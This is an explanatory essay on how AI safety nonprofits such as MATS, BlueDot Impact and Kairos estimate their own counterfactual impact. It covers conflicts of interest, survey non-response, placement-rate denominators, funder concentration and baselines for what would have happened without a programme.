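# Conflicts of interest when AI safety organizations estimate their own counterfactual impact

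## What an impact estimate contains and who has a stake in it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work happens in nonprofits funded by grants and donations, and many of them publish estimates of how much difference they have made. Each organization usually collects the data, picks the method and writes the text itself, then uses the result to raise money. Such an estimate is a self-assessment, meaning an impact estimate made by the organization whose impact it describes.

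Most of these estimates come from three kinds of organization. Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research claim to produce findings and methods that AI developers and governments would otherwise lack. Training fellowships such as MATS, which places junior researchers with experienced mentors, claim to produce researchers. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours claim that their advice leads people to move into AI safety work.

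An impact estimate is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the organization not acted. A fellowship may have fifty alumni with jobs in the field, but nobody can observe how many of them would hold the same jobs without the fellowship. Whoever makes the estimate has to assume that number and has room to be generous.

### The estimate as a product

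Almost any estimate by a fellowship or a career adviser comes down to a multiplication, even when the published version shows only one or two of the terms:

impact = N × p × c × r × v

- N is the number of people reached.
- p is the share of them who had the outcome that counts, such as a full-time job in AI safety.
- c is the share of those who would not have had the outcome otherwise.
- r is the share of the resulting roles that nobody else would have filled equally well.
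- v is the value of one such outcome, in whatever unit the organization prefers (years of research, dollars, points).

The formula applies more widely than it may seem to. If a programme only speeds up a career change, v is measured in months. If an alumnus founds an organization that would not otherwise exist, r for the new jobs there is close to 1. For a research nonprofit, N is the number of projects, p is the share that someone used, and r depends on whether another group would soon have found the same thing.

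Here is an invented fellowship with 200 alumni, estimated twice.

| Factor | Careful estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N, people reached | 200 | 200 |
| p, had the outcome | 40% | 60% |
| c, would not have had it otherwise | 30% | 45% |
| r, role not filled equally well by another | 40% | 60% |
| v, useful years of work per person | 2 | 3 |
| Impact, in years of work | 19.2 | 97.2 |

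Each of the last four factors is 1.5 times higher in the generous column, so the generous estimate is about five times the careful one (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). A reader who saw any one of the generous figures alone would have little reason to object to it. For example, two honest people could read the same survey and disagree about whether 30% or 45% of alumni needed the programme.

Honest error seldom produces a gap like this. Suppose each of the four factors is as likely to be 1.5 times too low as 1.5 times too high, and the errors are independent. All four will be too high only one time in sixteen, and the most common result is that two are too high and two too low, so the errors cancel. A fivefold overestimate becomes likely only when something biases every factor in the same direction. Even if each factor is only 20% too high, the final estimate roughly doubles.

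Published estimates usually leave out r, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Doing so in the careful column above would multiply the result by 2.5.

An impact estimate that multiplies averages can be too high even if every average is correct. Suppose ten alumni have jobs. Five are exceptional, worth 10 units each, and only one in ten of them needed the programme. The other five are worth 2 units each, and half of them needed it. The average value is 6 and the average share who needed the programme is 30%, so multiplying the averages gives 10 × 0.3 × 6 = 18 units. Counting the two groups separately gives 5 + 5 = 10. The estimate is too high in this way when the strongest participants are the ones most likely to have entered the field anyway, which is plausibly the case.

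### Who holds a stake, and in which factor

Someone has a conflict of interest when their judgement shapes a result they have a stake in, whether or not the stake changed their judgement. An estimate's author can therefore have a conflict even if the estimate is correct and the author is honest, but the conflict is still a reason to check the estimate.

Some organizations in the field already take steps to avoid financial conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving, the large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, said that by default it keeps no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the shares go to a malaria charity instead, so that Coefficient Giving's grants for AI policy stay independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. Giving the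 shares away removes the conflict whether or not they ever swayed a decision. The conflict in impact estimates is harder to remove, because the people who run a programme know the most about it.

The staff who draft the estimate can influence more of it than anyone else. They decide what counts as the outcome, whom to leave out of the denominator and how to interpret a survey answer of "possibly", so they can change p and c, and they can affect r by never mentioning it. Their salaries depend on the next grant, but belief in the organization's work is probably a stronger influence than money. People tend to take jobs at organizations whose approach they already believe in, and they may choose the more favorable of two defensible interpretations without noticing that they made a choice.

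Leaders who use the estimate to raise money may never work on the calculation themselves, but they choose which of its results to present. They decide which cohort to feature, whether "reached" means everyone who enrolled or only those who finished, and which unit gives the better headline figure. Through these choices they control N and v. They also decide whether to publish a disappointing result, and readers of the published number cannot see that decision.

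Alumni supply most of the evidence for c. Programmes that mention the baseline (the assumed course of events without the programme) generally get it by asking former participants what they would have done otherwise. Former participants may be grateful, and may still need a reference from a mentor or an introduction to an employer, which makes it awkward to tell the programme that they would have got where they are without it. Pride has the opposite effect, since people like to think that their careers are their own doing, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is stronger.

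BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses and publishes figures on what its graduates go on to do. On 4 September 2026, it took over Coefficient Giving's grants for career development and transition, according to Manifund. BlueDot wants to know how much its course helped a graduate, and it may now also decide whether that graduate gets a grant.

A funder who has backed an organization for years has a record of its own to defend, and a high estimate makes the earlier grants look wise. Its lever is mostly v, because grantees learn which outcomes the funder values and score themselves accordingly. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" (He has an interest as well, and discloses it: he runs an advisory firm for large donors and a small fund, and both would gain if donors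 spread their money more widely.)

Outside evaluators can also have a stake in the estimate. An outside check is a re-examination of an impact claim by someone the organization does not employ, but that person may still take its fee, hope for another commission, or share friends with its staff. Such an evaluator can move any factor on which the data allow more than one reading, in practice mainly c and v. Holton and Yagudin disclose ties of this kind in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The organizers of the camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers, commissioned the work from the consultancy Arb Research, whose directors had been participants and had friends in that community. The organizers could comment before publication, and the disclosure mentions no power to block it. Even an evaluator with no ties works largely from information that the organization provides.

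### Who reads the estimates

The same figure goes to readers who differ in how well they can judge it. Grant applications go to professionals who can ask for the spreadsheet. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, prepared an impact assessment for a funding application and published it only later, after public criticism of how little such programmes disclose. Donor appeals, in one of which the Talos Fellowship used its placement rate, reach people with less time and no access to the data. LASR Labs, another fellowship, has advertised the share of its alumni working in the field in recruitment posts, which are read by applicants deciding what to do next in their careers. The organization also uses the figure itself to choose what to expand and what to drop, and this is the only use in which an inflated figure also harms the organization that produced it.

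Among the readers with money, very few are large. Manifund, itself a small funder in the field, keeps a running tally.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
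| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025: Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |

These numbers are rough because Manifund calls many of them best guesses, some money appears in two rows, and Coefficient Giving's billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Including the few smaller funders on the list, Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of what Manifund expects for 2026, so funding appears to be getting less concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for much of that change, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by the start of November.

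In a statement under its old name, Coefficient Giving itself called its own giving and that of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It said that other donors could correct its blind spots and that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. Lewars proposes a stricter test than counting funders, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. He thinks many grantees would fail this test.

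The separate rows also overstate the number of independent decision-makers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two donors behind Good Ventures, provided $29 million of the roughly $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of the field, provided the rest. Both also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors pool the advice of part-time evaluators. Earlier, EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, reported in an update on its relations with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that the two had shared staff and that Open Philanthropy had supported it financially. The chairs of two of the funds had gone to work for Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds announced in the update that they would step down as chairs to separate the organizations.

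Small and new projects lost a funder in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that it no longer takes applications or donations. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each, and it gave many people in the field their first funding. The managers' notice, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives two main reasons for closing. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and some of the grants they liked best created legal and reputational trouble for the charity that housed the fund. They also say they did not pass on the name because the fund's record depended mostly on particular people's judgement, and a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned. That is a stricter view of who may claim credit for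 past results than fundraising usually encourages.

EA Funds replaced the old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, typically makes grants below $150,000, and has promised quarterly reports that include impact assessment. The old fund's former managers direct up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just founded. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The head of the new fund and the former head of the old one are both evaluators for the Commons, so some of the same people may assess an applicant to both the new fund and the Commons.

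Even fewer people check the funders. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends places to give, evaluates other organizations' funds before relying on them. Since 2023 it had relied on two for its work on catastrophic risk, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, but both closed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes the search for replacements. It approached eight candidates, and only one, which works on nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. Evaluations of other funds, including the Transformative AI Fund, have to wait until 2027.

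The pool of donors may soon grow substantially. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected about $40 billion a year in additional American philanthropy from AI wealth. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic had listed by late November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI company valuations. If he is right, the existing money and the new money could shrink together. If the new money does arrive, much of it will belong to people who have never read a fellowship's grant application, and they will rely more heavily on the headline impact estimate.

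### Why commission a check at all

AI Safety Camp's assessment is unusual among fellowships and training programmes because the organizers commissioned outsiders to do it and it was published in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in 2026 that he believed the camp had commissioned the analysis because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, while better-funded programmes had no strong incentive to do the same. He called this "a clear selection effect".

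A programme already above a funder's bar has little to gain from new information about its impact and much to lose, and the reverse is true for a programme below the bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a favourable report and an unfavourable one are equally likely. A programme with a 90% chance of having its grant renewed might gain five percentage points from good news and lose forty from bad news, so on average a report lowers its chance by 17.5 points. A programme with a 10% chance might gain thirty points and can lose no more than ten, so on average a report raises its chance by ten points. The best-funded programmes therefore have the least reason to pay for a test of their claims, and a wave of new funding would weaken the motive further.

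The camp did have trouble raising money. Its organizers published an appeal titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and in the discussion one commenter estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. Still, Kidd was guessing at a motive, and people can want both money and the truth. He also had a stake in the answer, because by his own account MATS has more money than any of the programmes he was comparing, and his explanation makes a missing outside check look like a matter of incentives rather than a shortcoming. He seems to have been aware of the general problem, since he said he would fund an independent evaluator for AI safety, modelled on the charity evaluator GiveWell, if not for his obvious conflict of interest.

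If he is right about the incentive, a reader should be careful about treating the lack of an outside check as evidence that a programme is either good or weak. We would expect both kinds of programme to lack one when their funders are content.

Conflicts of interest may do less damage than this suggests, because expert funders discount what applicants tell them and some investigate for themselves. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed but unpublished internal investigations of MATS's impact, and he argued that a funder who understands the research may do this better than an independent evaluator who does not. That is probably true of the technical judgements inside v, but it is less clear for c and r. A commenter replied that a grantmaker's task is to choose the best of the grants on offer, which is different from working out how much of the outcome a programme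 caused. Discounting also encourages exaggeration, because if funders halve every claim, an organization that reported honestly gets only half the credit it is due.

Organizations also have reason to fear being caught inflating a figure. The field is small and alumni talk to funders, so exposure would make an organization's other claims less credible too. With so few large funders, losing one programme officer's confidence could end an organization. This deterrent is strongest for claims that an outsider can check, such as whether a named person holds a named job. It hardly discourages inflating c, because the only evidence is a survey in the organization's own files and no later event will ever show the answer to be wrong.

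The best argument for trusting self-assessments is that organizations need accurate figures to make good decisions. A fellowship that believes its own inflated number will expand the wrong programme, and this matters to most people who run these organizations because they took the job out of concern for the outcome. But this is a reason for internal estimates to be accurate, not published ones. A leader can base decisions on a sober internal estimate and publish a more flattering one, or can do without an estimate and rely on mentors' opinions and the quality of the next batch of applicants.

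## Who was counted and what counted as success

A training programme's headline figure is usually a placement rate, such as "X% of our alumni work in AI safety". This is p in the product given earlier, the share of people reached who had the outcome that counts. Outsiders can check p more easily than c or r, because people tend to announce their jobs online. But an accurate placement rate can still mislead, depending on whom the programme counted and what it counted as a placement.

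A hypothetical course enrols 1,000 people. Of these, 600 finish, 240 of the finishers answer a follow-up survey, and 60 of the respondents report having a job in AI safety.

| Denominator | People | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 240 | 25% |
| Finished the course | 600 | 10% |
| Enrolled | 1,000 | 6% |

The course could truthfully advertise "25% of respondents", and many readers would take that to mean 25% of everyone who enrolled. The 10% and 6% figures are probably too low, since some people who didn't answer the survey will have jobs in the field. But people with good news are probably more willing to answer, so 25% is probably too high for graduates as a whole.

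The outcome needs a definition too. "A job in AI safety" might mean only a permanent research post, or it might include internships, PhDs, a few months of independent work on a grant and engineering jobs at AI companies. When a surprised reader asked the compiler of some fellowship statistics how they had defined working in AI safety, the compiler admitted to having no formal definition and "eyeballing it". A count of alumni who "have gone on to work" in the field, rather than those who currently "work" in it, may also include people who left after a summer.

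A count taken a month after a course ends misses most of the people who will eventually find jobs, while one taken three years later includes them along with people who owe their jobs to a later degree or another fellowship. Either date is defensible, but a programme that counts several times and publishes its best result will overstate what it did. The same is true if it tracks several measures and publishes only the best one. If a programme tracks ten independent outcomes, each with a one-in-ten chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Evaluators therefore want a programme to write down its main measure, and when it will be taken, before a cohort starts.

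### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed the results that 17 talent programmes had published. She used AI to find and extract figures, then checked each one against the programme's live page. She said she had no stake in any of the programmes and had attended none of them. She posted the results on a public forum herself and mentioned no client or funder, but she offered to help design a better study, so she has a mild professional interest in the gap she found.

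| What she looked for | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The missing response rates are the hardest to excuse. A comparison group takes work, whereas an organization that has run a survey already knows how many people answered it. (A programme that never ran a survey has no response rate to publish, so "2 of 17" makes the omission look slightly more common than it is.)

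Checking by hand will expose a number that the AI misread but not a document that it never found, so the zeros depend on how thorough the search was. They have held up so far, and Ryan Kidd, who replied at length for MATS, disputed none of the counts. The 17 entries cover 14 organizations, because the list includes both Kairos, which runs training programmes, and three of its programmes. This hardly matters for a count of zero but would matter for anyone turning "2 of 17" into a percentage. She counted only what programmes publish, so her counts would miss a careful analysis in a funder's private files.

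Three of her examples show how much a reader can learn from the wording alone:

- BlueDot Impact claimed that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months". The time limit is clear. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method.
- LASR Labs claimed that "90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety/security". The wording covers anyone who ever did such work, and "security" widens the field. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so one person moves a cohort's figure by six to eight percentage points.
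- The Talos Fellowship claimed 70% of its alumni, and gave the count, 58 of 83. A sceptic could ask for the 58 names and look them up, which makes this the most useful of the three.

Thomas-Walters noticed that higher figures appeared in less rigorous documents. LASR's 90% appeared only in recruitment posts and Talos's 70% only in a donation appeal, and neither organization had published an impact report. MATS and ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp, did publish reports, which gave lower figures and discussed their limitations. This is suggestive, but she was comparing different programmes, and LASR may place more of its alumni than ARENA does. Better evidence would be one programme giving a higher figure in an advertisement than in its own report. She found several organizations whose placement figures differed between their own pages, and attributed the differences to staff updating some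 pages and not others. Because she chose not to name these organizations, an outsider can't tell whether the higher figures tend to be in the advertisements.

She also thought that better-funded organizations were less rigorous. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, published an outside assessment in full, while BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, published the unexplained 25%. MATS is an exception, because she counted it among the most transparent even though it is, by Kidd's account, the richest of them.

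### Working through the MATS survey

MATS published enough detail for readers to test its headline figure. In September 2024, it reported on a survey of alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them said they were working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on keeping control of systems that might not.

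Seventy-two people at 46% implies about 157 alumni. Some 56 of them reported working in the field, 16 reported something else, and about 85 did not answer. If R is the response rate, s the share of respondents who work in the field and q the unknown share of non-respondents who do, then

true share = R × s + (1 − R) × q

With q = 0 the true share is 36%, and with q = 1 it is 90%. The gap between these bounds is 1 − R, here 54 percentage points, whatever the respondents said. Neither extreme is credible, but a reader can't determine from the survey alone where the true share lies between them.

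The 78% also combines two answers. About 49% of respondents were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% were "conducting alignment research independently". A funder who wants to know how many alumni got jobs at organizations would count only the 49%, and even that includes interns.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Working or interning | Including independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
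| None are in the field | 22% | 36% |
| Half as likely as respondents | 35% | 57% |
| As likely as respondents | 49% | 78% |
| All are in the field | 76% | 90% |

It is debatable whether independent research belongs in the count. Some people choose it, and it produces some very good work, but others do it while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful. Another, whose answer MATS printed as representative, was a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS did not show which box either respondent ticked.

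MATS correctly labelled the 78% placement figure as a share of respondents. Elsewhere in the same report it wrote "alumni" instead, as in "68% of alumni had published alignment research", but that figure is also a share of the 72 respondents. The definition of publishing is generous too, since the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The report also contains a second 78%, for people who said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, and it is easy to confuse with the placement figure.

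MATS reported that 64% of respondents who had got past a first interview and shared the details accepted a job offer. About 39 respondents had got past a first interview, so even if all of them shared details, the 64% represents at most about 25 people, or 16% of all alumni. Others may have found work without a formal application, so 16% is not an estimate of how many alumni have jobs. Quoting the 64% without its conditions would badly mislead applicants about their chances.

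A correction to the report shows how much the choice of whom to count can change the results of a small sample. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. It later found that two of the five people behind that figure had not finished the programme in the period covered, and that two more had first answered in September 2024, too late for the main data. That left one person in 72, or 1.4%. Including the two late answers would make it 3 in 74, or 4.1%. MATS reasonably argued that adding only those two would mislead, because several other alumni had also answered late. The correction did lower the figure that critics of the programme would care most about, but MATS printed it with the 4.1% figure and descriptions of all three people, so readers can choose for themselves. I would trust a report more for including a note like this.

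Searching online for a random sample of 20 of the 85 non-respondents would narrow the 54-point gap and take a day at most. If the searches found eight of them working in the field, that would suggest that about 40% of non-respondents do, which would put the overall share at about 57%, give or take ten points.

In the discussion below the report, MATS said that the survey data were incomplete, and that it was separately researching where every alumnus had ended up and would share the result. When Kidd answered the audit in 2026, he was still quoting the 2024 survey and said that an updated analysis was under way. The programme now takes more than 100 people per cohort, so the 157 alumni of its first four cohorts are a fairly small share of everyone it has trained.

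An unsigned web analysis of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 cannot fill the gap. Its text gives the share of respondents at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, but its table gives 83% to 100% for every cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier AI companies and 94% of them at AI safety organizations, so the categories either overlap heavily or contain a coding error. The analysis includes a warning that people who choose to answer such surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones. If that was also true in 2024, the share of all alumni in the field then was below 78%.

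### Looking people up instead of asking them

For an early course, BlueDot Impact did roughly what MATS had promised. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a course with 450 applications and 342 offers. Staff used the application forms to judge who was already working on AI safety at the start, then searched profiles, personal websites and blog posts to see who was doing so later. They counted 18 people working on AI safety at the start and 123 later, which is 36% of the 342 people offered places.

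This is a much better basis for a claim than the 25% that Thomas-Walters criticized. The denominator appears to be everyone to whom BlueDot offered a place, so people who dropped out stay in it. Nobody falls out for failing to answer a survey. BlueDot also subtracted the people who were already in the field, and reported an increase of 105, or 31 percentage points. MATS gave no such starting figure beside its 78%. (An increase over time is still not counterfactual impact, because some of the 105 would have moved anyway.)

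Searching can also misclassify people. Someone who works for a government and keeps no public profile will look like a failure, while someone who blogs about AI risk in the evenings may look like a success, depending on what the searcher accepts as a sign of safety work. At BlueDot, the searchers worked for the organization they were assessing. I think a survey with few responses is still worse, because an outsider can't repeat it the way they can repeat a search.

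BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 per student. If that covered everything, including salaries, the course cost about £150,000, or a little over £1,400 for each additional person in the field. A reader of one of ARENA's impact reports matched it to a public grant of £245,895 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and noted that four participants had found AI safety jobs within about four weeks. If the reader had the right grant, that is about £61,000 per job, more than forty times BlueDot's figure. Most of this difference probably comes from how the programmes counted outcomes rather than from their efficiency. ARENA counted almost immediately, when few participants could have finished a hiring process, while BlueDot counted later and accepted a broader range of evidence. Thomas-Walters found a full cost per outcome at only one programme, and such figures are of little use for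 comparing programmes until they agree on which outcome to count and when.

Kairos also searched, but published only the number of successes, not the number of participants. It wrote in its announcement of a two-year, $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving that a "shallow retrospective" had identified around 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, then staff checked each apparent success by hand and kept only people at organizations that Kairos itself considers aligned with its mission. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and as a count it probably is, because the manual check removed false successes but didn't add people the agent had missed.

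To put the figure of eighty in proportion, readers need to know how many people Kairos has trained. In an earlier hiring notice, Kairos said it had trained over 600 people in its first year. Eighty of 600 would be 13%, and the true share must be lower because Kairos has trained many more people since. Many of the newer participants have hardly had time to find a job, though, so a fair rate would need separate figures for each cohort. Kairos also took over two of its programmes from other organizations, so a search of "all historical program data" could include people who took part before Kairos was in charge.

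Kairos's retrospective covered past participants in general and found around 80 successes among them. Thomas-Walters wrote that it covered around 80 people and that Kairos had used it to raise the $50 million. Kairos reported the grant and the retrospective in the same post but didn't say that the grant depended on the retrospective. Coefficient Giving may have had much better evidence, or may have decided mainly on its opinion of the team.

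A less noticed figure in the same announcement depends even more on who is in the sample. Kairos used to think its best participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. The change made Kairos considerably more eager to fund students and others early in their careers. The new estimate covers only the most promising people, perhaps the top 10% in one programme and the top 30% in another, and Kairos admits that it is hard to say exactly who belongs to this group. If staff judge promise partly by how quickly someone gets started, their choice of whom to include will itself shorten the estimate.

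Differences in follow-up time can produce the same effect. Anyone who joined a programme nine months ago and already has a job found it in nine months or less, and those in the cohort who will take longer are not yet in the data. An average over people who have found work will therefore make recent cohorts look faster than earlier ones even if nothing has changed. Comparing cohorts at the same age avoids this, for example by calculating what share of everyone who joined each cohort had found work within nine months. Kairos may have done this, but if it did not, it has based part of its growth plan on an artefact.

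### Choosing the measure beforehand

ML4Good was not among the 17 programmes, but the audit prompted it to publish its impact assessment. By its own account, the assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats beside the headline figure. It also tries to extrapolate to alumni who did not answer the survey, which in the terms above means choosing a value for q. The least careful choice is to set q equal to s, as every programme implicitly does when it presents its respondents' figure as the figure for all alumni. It is more cautious to estimate q from people who replied only after several reminders, on the assumption that they resemble those who never replied. Looking up a random sample is better still. A reader of any such extrapolation should first find the value of q, then check how much the headline figure changes when q is halved.

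Preventing survey non-response is easier than extrapolating from the people who respond. An organizer of AI safety bootcamps described having applicants commit, when they apply, to completing the surveys afterwards. The commitment is unsigned, but applicants make it when they most want to please the programme.

ML4Good had no comparison group, but said it would aim for one with its next cohort. It reported choosing its measures after the cohorts had run but before the alumni survey. This prevents staff from picking whichever measure looks best in the survey data, but they could still choose one on which they already know their alumni have done well, because months of messages and reunions will have given them a fair idea. The effect of this knowledge is probably modest for a measure as obvious as full-time work in the field, and larger for something like "impactful roles".

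One commenter on the audit thought all this was a distraction, arguing that programmes obviously work and so should define a short-term metric and hire a talented manager with an incentive to raise it. That would settle the measure in advance, but it would also give the manager, who is best placed to decide borderline cases, a personal stake in p, so somebody else would have to do the counting.

A more serious complaint was that placements are too narrow a measure. A selective fellowship also saves employers time by screening candidates, introduces future co-founders, and steers some alumni from technical research into jobs where the field has a greater shortage of people. Thomas-Walters agreed about the screening and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. These benefits are real, but a programme that chooses which ones to cite afterwards will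 always find one that went well, so it would have to name the ones it is aiming for at the start.

Counting participants equally also hides large differences in their impact. Someone who had worked with ML4Good said that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined, though this was a rough estimate based on circumstantial evidence. If it is right, a cohort in which only the best three find jobs probably does more good than one in which only the other 12 do, even though its placement rate is 20% rather than 80%.

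## What is assumed to have happened without the programme

A placement rate can be used to estimate counterfactual impact only if it is compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result more than any choice about whom to count.

A hypothetical alumna leaves a fellowship for a research job at an AI safety organization and stays for five years. The fellowship can measure its effect on her against four baselines, listed here from most to least favourable to the fellowship.

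| Baseline | What the fellowship can count | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| She would never have entered the field | Five years of work | What similar people who did not attend were doing several years later |
| She would have entered nine months later (a speed-up) | Nine months of work | The dates on which fellows and similar people started their first jobs |
| She would have entered just as soon anyway | Nothing, unless she now does the job better | What she had lined up when she applied, and how similar people fared |
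| Someone equally good would have taken the role (replacement) | Nothing, whatever she would have done herself | The employer's view of the next candidate on the list |

The first three baselines concern the person and the fourth concerns the job, and an estimate needs an assumption about both. For example, an alumna who would never have heard of AI safety without the fellowship still adds nothing by taking a post if the runner-up would have done it just as well.

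It takes time to distinguish people who would never have entered the field from those who would have entered later. An applicant whom the fellowship rejected may have no job in the field after one year and a good one after three, so an early comparison will count delays as permanent losses. A programme that claims credit for all five years of an alumna's work has to follow similar people for about that long, or state how many of them it expects to enter the field late.

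Replacement is harder to judge because it also depends on what the runner-up does instead. She may take another AI safety job and displace a third person, who may displace a fourth, and so on. If the chain ends with someone leaving for a different field, the number of people in AI safety is unchanged, though their quality may have improved. The field gains a person if the chain ends at a post that would have stayed empty. So r depends largely on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs, which may differ between junior researchers and senior managers.

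Thomas-Walters found nothing on replacement from any of the 17 programmes in her audit. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired "a candidate who they weren't otherwise exploring". She also cited a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers, and who expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If Żurek is right, many junior posts have several good applicants, and r for a typical fellow is well below 1. Employers could test this easily, because they know how long their vacancies stay open and how often they readvertise, and a hiring manager can say on the day of an offer who else was in the final group.

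The usual replacement argument doesn't apply to alumni who create jobs. MATS printed an alumnus's statement that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", which uses the "never" baseline. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group, claimed only a speed-up, saying that something like his group's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway but more than a year later. Each claim is one founder's opinion, though founders probably know more about how their organizations began than most alumni know about why an employer chose them.

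### Admissions or training

Programmes try to admit the people most likely to succeed, who are also the most likely to succeed without help. Because of this selection problem, a high placement rate can come from good admissions, good training or both, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

Suppose determined applicants have an 80% chance of entering the field unaided and undecided applicants have a 20% chance. One programme admits nine determined people for every undecided one and teaches them nothing useful. Its placement rate will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. A second programme admits only undecided people and doubles their chances, so its placement rate is 40%. A donor comparing placement rates would choose the first programme, even though it adds nobody to the field and the second adds 20 people for every 100 it trains.

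Real programmes fall somewhere between these two, and the selective ones openly report how selective they are. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and some mentors accepted fewer than 3% of theirs. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score on a coding test, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS attributed most of its expected impact to "identifying and developing talent among the most promising applicants". Identifying talent and developing it are separate services, but a programme judged by its placement rate gets equal credit for both.

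Applicants also select themselves before a programme chooses among them. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". He concluded that the people running such a course can never know which of their graduates' later steps it caused. This is too pessimistic, because near-miss applicants, whom a programme narrowly rejected, were also interested enough to apply. Comparing fellows with them removes much of the effect of prior interest.

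Admissions panels may not be able to predict which applicants will succeed. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) found that judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition did not correlate with businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. If fellowship panels do no better, admitted and rejected applicants differ less than the acceptance rate suggests, and more of the fellows' later success is due to training. But it is probably easier to assess research ability than to predict business success, since applicants can do a sample of the work, and many MATS mentors set demanding questions and tasks. Even a panel that chose at random would be choosing among people who had decided to apply.

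### What MATS alumni said about the alternative

In the 2024 survey behind MATS's placement rate, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must be a share of those with a publication, or about 38 of 49 people. Those 38 make up 53% of respondents and 24% of the roughly 157 alumni.

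Pooling "possibly" with "probably" hides most of the information in the answers. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means a 75% chance, then 38 answers of "possibly" would mean that MATS caused about 8 of the 49 authors to publish, while 38 answers of "probably" would mean about 29. Publishing the two counts separately would add one line to the report.

A more basic difficulty is that almost no publication would exist if its author had spent those months elsewhere. A scholar who works with a MATS mentor on the mentor's topic would have written something different at home, so they can truthfully say that the paper probably would not have happened without MATS. A funder needs to know whether the scholar would have produced work of similar value without the programme, and the 78% figure has little bearing on that.

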